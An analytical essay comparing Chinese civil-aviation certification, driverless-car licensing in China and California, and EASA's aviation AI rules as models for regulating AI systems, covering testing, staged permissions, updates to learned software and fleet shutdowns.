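The CAAC approves a passenger aircraft's design before operators can sell tickets for it. This works because an aircraft does little harm until it flies, and a manufacturer can test it away from the public. An AI developer's tests may be harder to contain. A model with an internet connection can affect outside systems during testing, and a company's staff may use it for months before customers can. Approval just before sale would come too late for those risks, so an AI regulator would also need powers over testing and internal use.

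Special conditions let the CAAC certify an aircraft that fitted no existing standard. An AI regulator could likewise write requirements for a single product, such as a model that gives medical advice, without waiting for a general law. This approach requires staff who know the product well enough to notice what the applicant has left out. The CAAC is short of certifiers, and experts quoted by 经济日报 say few people understand both civil aviation and AI.

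Regulators can also start with narrow permissions and widen them. The EH216-S, for example, may fly only by day over thinly populated land. This approach works only if each stage produces evidence about the next. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent draft payments for a year before allowing it to send them. The drafts would show how often the agent gets an amount wrong, but much less about how it would behave once fraudsters know it can move money.

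China now requires new drones to be registered before take-off and to transmit their identity in flight. This works because manufacturers build the controls into the product, which makes it easier to comply than to evade the rules. Cloud companies could attach an identity to every AI agent they host, and websites could refuse agents without one. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer would escape this system, as the owner of a home-built drone does. Downloading a model, however, takes far less skill than building a drone.

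To ground a fleet, regulators need to know who operates it and have a safe way to stop it. Officials could halt much of China's light flying after the Beijing crash because few companies do it and a parked aeroplane is harmless. But stopping a fleet can be dangerous. On the evening of 31 March 2026, dozens of driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped at the same time on main roads and flyovers in Wuhan, according to Electronic Times' *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026). Some passengers were stuck inside for a long time, the emergency call function failed in some cars, and other vehicles ran into the back of stationary ones. Police blamed a system fault, but a regulator's order for every car to halt at once could have had the same effects. Similarly, a hospital that relies on an AI model can safely switch it off only if the staff can still work without it.

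### Where the analogy fails

Aviation has features that make these methods easier to apply. General-purpose AI models have few of these features, and driverless cars are somewhere in between.

| | Passenger aircraft | Driverless car | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses it | one aviation authority | road and vehicle authorities, often local | usually no single agency |
| Where officials can stop it | factories, landing sites, airspace | depots and public roads | data centres and cloud services, but not downloaded copies |
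| What counts as a failure | agreed categories, from minor to catastrophic | crashes and traffic violations | depends on the user and the purpose |
| How often the product changes | rarely, and with approval | with each software update | new versions every few months |

Even aviation in China does not strictly have a single regulator, because the CAAC alone certifies aircraft but other authorities control the airspace. A company selling a passenger aircraft there still knows which office must approve it, whereas a company selling one AI model to schools, banks and clinics deals with a different authority for each, and possibly with none for the model itself.

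The largest difference between aviation and AI is probably that aviation has agreed failure categories. Engineers can call the loss of all motors catastrophic because it has the same result whoever is on board. An AI model's answer about a toxic chemical may help a factory's safety officer or a poisoner. A regulator would have to judge the answer together with the user's purpose, which the model's developer often can't know.

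Certification also assumes that the operator wants to land safely, so it does not protect against a pilot who crashes on purpose, as happened in Beijing. Deliberate misuse is one of the main risks of AI models, so a regulator can't leave it to others, as an aircraft certifier usually does.

AI does have physical chokepoints of a kind, because training the most powerful models requires large data centres and advanced chips. Regulators can use these before a developer releases a model, but afterwards only if the developer keeps control of it.

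### Why learned software strains certification

Engineers write conventional flight software from a list of requirements, so inspectors can ask which lines of code meet each requirement and which test covers those lines. They cannot trace requirements through learned software in this way. A network that recognises power cables consists of millions of numbers that a training program adjusted until the network gave good answers on example images, and no inspector can identify which part handles cables in fog.

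The obvious alternative is to test every possible input, which is out of the question. Even a small black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take this many forms:

256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸²

Testers therefore use a sample and argue that it represents the conditions the aircraft will meet. The sample can be large and still prove little. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test images, its true error rate is unlikely to be above three in a million. An aircraft that analyses ten images a second gets through 36,000 an hour, so that result is compatible with about one mistake every nine hours:

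36,000 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.1 per hour

Most single mistakes would do no harm, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. But errors tend to repeat from one image to the next. If fog hides a cable in one image, it will probably hide it in the next ten. The result also holds only for flights through scenes like those in the test images.

Updates cause a separate problem. A type certificate covers one design, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes to it. If a company replaces a motor, inspectors can concentrate on the motor and the parts it affects, but retraining a neural network on new images may change almost all its parameters at once. The new version may recognise cranes better but cables worse, so inspectors have no obvious reason to trust the old test results.

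One solution is to freeze the software and treat each new version as a new design. This is safe but slow, and known errors stay in service while new versions wait for approval. Another is to let the network suggest a path while simple conventional software checks it and stops the aircraft if the path breaks a fixed rule. Inspectors can then certify the checker thoroughly and rely less on the network. This works when a rule, such as a minimum distance from a known building, can express the danger. It does not help with an obstacle that only the network can detect.

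### EASA's rules for aviation AI

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has published the most work on governing AI in aviation. Its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities divides aviation AI into four levels by the role people play (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | helps a person to understand a situation or decide |
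| 2 | takes some decisions or actions while a person oversees it |
| 3 | operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a new draft of its guidance for applicants. A pilotless passenger aircraft that used a learned system to avoid obstacles without waiting for its crew would probably be at level 3, which the November proposal does not cover.

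EASA addresses the listing problem by asking for evidence about the data as well as the finished software. Applicants would describe the conditions in which the system should work, show that their training images represent those conditions, and test how the system behaves in rare cases. They would also have to monitor it in service for "data drift", a gradual change in its input. This approach is sensible, but it depends on whether applicants have collected the right images, which is also hard to establish.

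EASA also warns that the usual safeguard, a human "in the loop", is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. They need training, clear alerts and a workable way to take over. The override that Chinese drone rules require is of little use to someone who has two seconds to notice that a drone has gone wrong.

Ding and colleagues recommend testing low-altitude aircraft and the AI in them in a "digital range", a detailed simulation of aircraft, traffic and surroundings. Engineers could run safety trials there much faster than in real airspace, for example by exposing a learned system to thousands of storms in a week. The simulation could not reveal a danger that its designers had failed to include, so evidence from real flights would still matter.

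### The CAAC's policy on AI

The CAAC issued its own AI policy on 5 December 2025. It lists 42 uses across six areas, including safety, operations, logistics and supervision, according to SESEC's *China Issued Opinions on Promoting “AI+ Civil Aviation”*. The CAAC wants the industry to have integrated AI into all six areas by 2027. By 2030 it wants much deeper use and a gradually improving system for governing AI and keeping it safe.

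The order of those goals is a weakness, because widespread use is due three years before the safety system, which has no firm completion date. But the CAAC plans to set standards for testing and certifying AI, and to try them out in pilot programmes. If the standards are in place before AI controls anything in flight, the order will do little harm.

So far, most uses of AI in aviation are on the ground. *AI与民航融合发展* (Wang, 2026) describes a China Southern Airlines platform that predicts fuel use and saved more than 230,000 tonnes in 2025. It also describes a system at HNA, another airline group, that has more than 1,600 fault-prediction models and has found over 200 potential faults. Engineers can inspect a part before acting on a predicted fault. According to CCTV, Han Jun, the CAAC's deputy head, told an industry conference in September 2026 that AI's main purpose in aviation is to strengthen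 existing work and safety, not to replace people.

Some ground uses of AI can still affect flights. In May 2026 China told ICAO that it was using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in aeronautical information services (*Application Research and Exploration of Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Information*, 2026). One tool helps staff issue the notices that warn pilots of hazards such as a closed runway, and another summarises such information before a flight. A summary that left out a closed runway would be dangerous even if every part of the aircraft worked, and no type certificate covers the tool. The best protection is for a person to check the summary against the original, but this uses up much of the time the tool saves.

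Industry ambitions already exceed what certifiers can handle. 经济日报 quotes the chairman of TravelSky, the state company that runs China's main airline booking systems, on giving operating systems the ability to repair and "evolve" themselves. This may be a reasonable risk in a booking system, but a flight control system that changed itself would no longer match the design the CAAC had approved.

### Driverless cars in China

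Chinese cities license driverless taxis separately, so a company may be allowed to operate in one city but not another. This limits the number of people exposed to a new system, much as local trials do for eVTOLs. But a company that operates in ten cities may run the same software in all of them, so a fault found in one city could also occur in the others.

The authorities treated the Wuhan failure that way. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that they froze permits for driverless taxis for several months and began issuing them again in July 2026. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta, a different company, obtained a test licence in Shenzhen as the freeze ended. By the end of October, according to Caixin, driverless taxi companies were expanding their fleets faster and looking for ways to make money. The freeze gave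 officials time to check whether other companies had the same weakness, but it also held up firms whose cars had not failed while they were deciding how much to invest.

The market is much larger for ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person remains responsible. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on a motorway in Anhui, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact. The next month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in carmakers and told them to test such systems fully, state their limits and stop exaggerating what they could do. Reuters reported that carmakers would also need approval before using remote software updates to test and improve these systems in customers' cars. In September the ministry proposed a mandatory safety standard.

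The rule on updates is the closest that China's car regulators have come to aviation practice. The reason for it is that a car whose software has changed is no longer quite the car that officials approved. However, the rule also delays fixes for dangerous errors, which companies want to make immediately. Aviation deals with this through mandatory safety instructions that regulators can issue quickly, and car regulators would need something similar.

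The government kept promoting the technology while it tightened the rules. Also in September 2025, seven agencies including the industry ministry and the CAAC published a plan for AI in transport. Driver assistance was the first field it listed, according to Huanqiu's *七部门:到2027年建成一批“人工智能+交通运输”标志性创新工程*, and the agencies want AI widely used in typical transport settings by 2027. The ministry that has to approve the updates therefore also has a deadline for getting the product into wide use, as the CAAC does with eVTOLs.

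### California and Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in stages. A company tests first with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, as well as a structured safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

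The mileage requirement is modest. A company that drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone has shown only that its injury rate is unlikely to be worse than about one per 17,000 miles. American drivers cover about 80 million miles for each death. As with eVTOL trials, the case for safety has to rest mostly on the engineering argument, because the test miles mainly catch systems that are obviously bad.

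The same rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, whereas the data the CAAC requires from drone delivery companies do not include failure rates. California also lets emergency officials close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes. This is more useful than a general halt because the cars drive away instead of stopping where they are.

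The case of Waymo, Google's sister company, shows that a regulator can withdraw permission in stages as well as extend it. The DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports, and Waymo began to offer the public rides on freeways that month. It paused them in May 2026 and then recalled its cars, after more than a dozen had entered closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

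The recall offers the most useful lesson for AI. Waymo had found the fault, reported it, changed its system and put the cars back on the freeway, and then the fault recurred. A carmaker that replaces a defective brake can be fairly sure the new part works in every car, but a company that corrects learned driving software has to show that the correction also works at construction sites that look different from the ones it tested.

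Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also cites Waymo's claim to have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The claim and the ban can both be justified, because an average over millions of miles of city streets can be excellent while one situation, in which freeway workers need protection, remains dangerous. A regulator that looked only at the average would have missed that danger.

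The order was narrower than China's halt to light flying. It applied to one company and one kind of road, and Waymo's city rides continued. The DMV announced its reason and what Waymo must prove before it can return, but it made the order public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect, and has given no timetable for a decision. The DMV can also go much further. Another company, Cruise, lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

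Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Strict rules in one large market can therefore protect people elsewhere, at least when the company fears for its reputation.

### How China governs AI models

China already checks some AI models before the public can use them. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion. Like type certification for aircraft, these checks come before public use, but they deal largely with what a model writes, including banned political material, while aircraft certifiers assess how often something will fail and who will be hurt.

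Checking what a model writes is a poor way to judge the safety of an AI agent, which can delete files or send money without writing anything forbidden. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so the regulator has little involvement in testing before public release.

In November 2026 the NDRC, China's economic planner, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could close the gap before release and cover updates afterwards, depending on how the drafters write them. The Civil Aviation Law took almost a decade to revise, and the drone regulations took effect well before that work was finished. A general AI law may also take time, and binding rules may well come first through regulations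 and mandatory standards.

The NDRC also promotes the industries that AI is supposed to transform, which raises the same conflict as in the low-altitude economy. An AI regulator in China would also lack an equivalent of the CAAC's certification staff, who have decades of practice in refusing designs.

### What scholars make of China's policy experiments

In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), the best-known favourable account of China's approach, the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann argued that local governments try out new policies under central direction, and the leadership adopts the successful ones nationally. This lets the country change course without relying entirely on an untested law. Zhu Keli makes a similar case for the low-altitude economy, telling 经济参考报 that the revised Civil Aviation Law moves the sector from local trials to a stable national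 framework and clarifies the powers of central and local government.

The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang analysed four decades of policy trials in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) and found that more than 80% took place in localities that were richer than average. To make trials succeed, local officials put in extra resources that the rest of the country could not match later. Central officials did not fully allow for this when they judged the results. In *High Wire* (2024), a book on China's technology companies, the legal scholar Angela Zhang criticises a system of regulation that swings between leniency and harsh crackdowns because lower-level officials act on signals from the top.

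The low-altitude economy supports part of each account. Heilmann is right that methods spread, since the police now promote a simpler flight-approval process that began in Shanghai and Sichuan. The evidence favors Wang and Yang more strongly on how places are chosen. The CAAC's test zones had to show that they already had a drone industry and money, and Hefei pays companies for certificates and flights, which a poor county could not afford. A delivery network that does well in Hefei may therefore do badly elsewhere. The zones' reports are not public, so it is unknown whether central officials correct for this.

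Events in the summer of 2026 fit Zhang's account quite well. Officials halted most light flying within days, and permits for driverless taxis had stopped a few months earlier. But "lenient" poorly describes the earlier treatment of the EH216-S, which had been in trials under tight limits for more than a year when the crash happened.

Zhu's claim that the law will end such swings is the hardest to judge, because the law took effect only five days after the crash. 财新网 reported slower approvals in August, which suggests that the law had not yet given companies the stability he expects.
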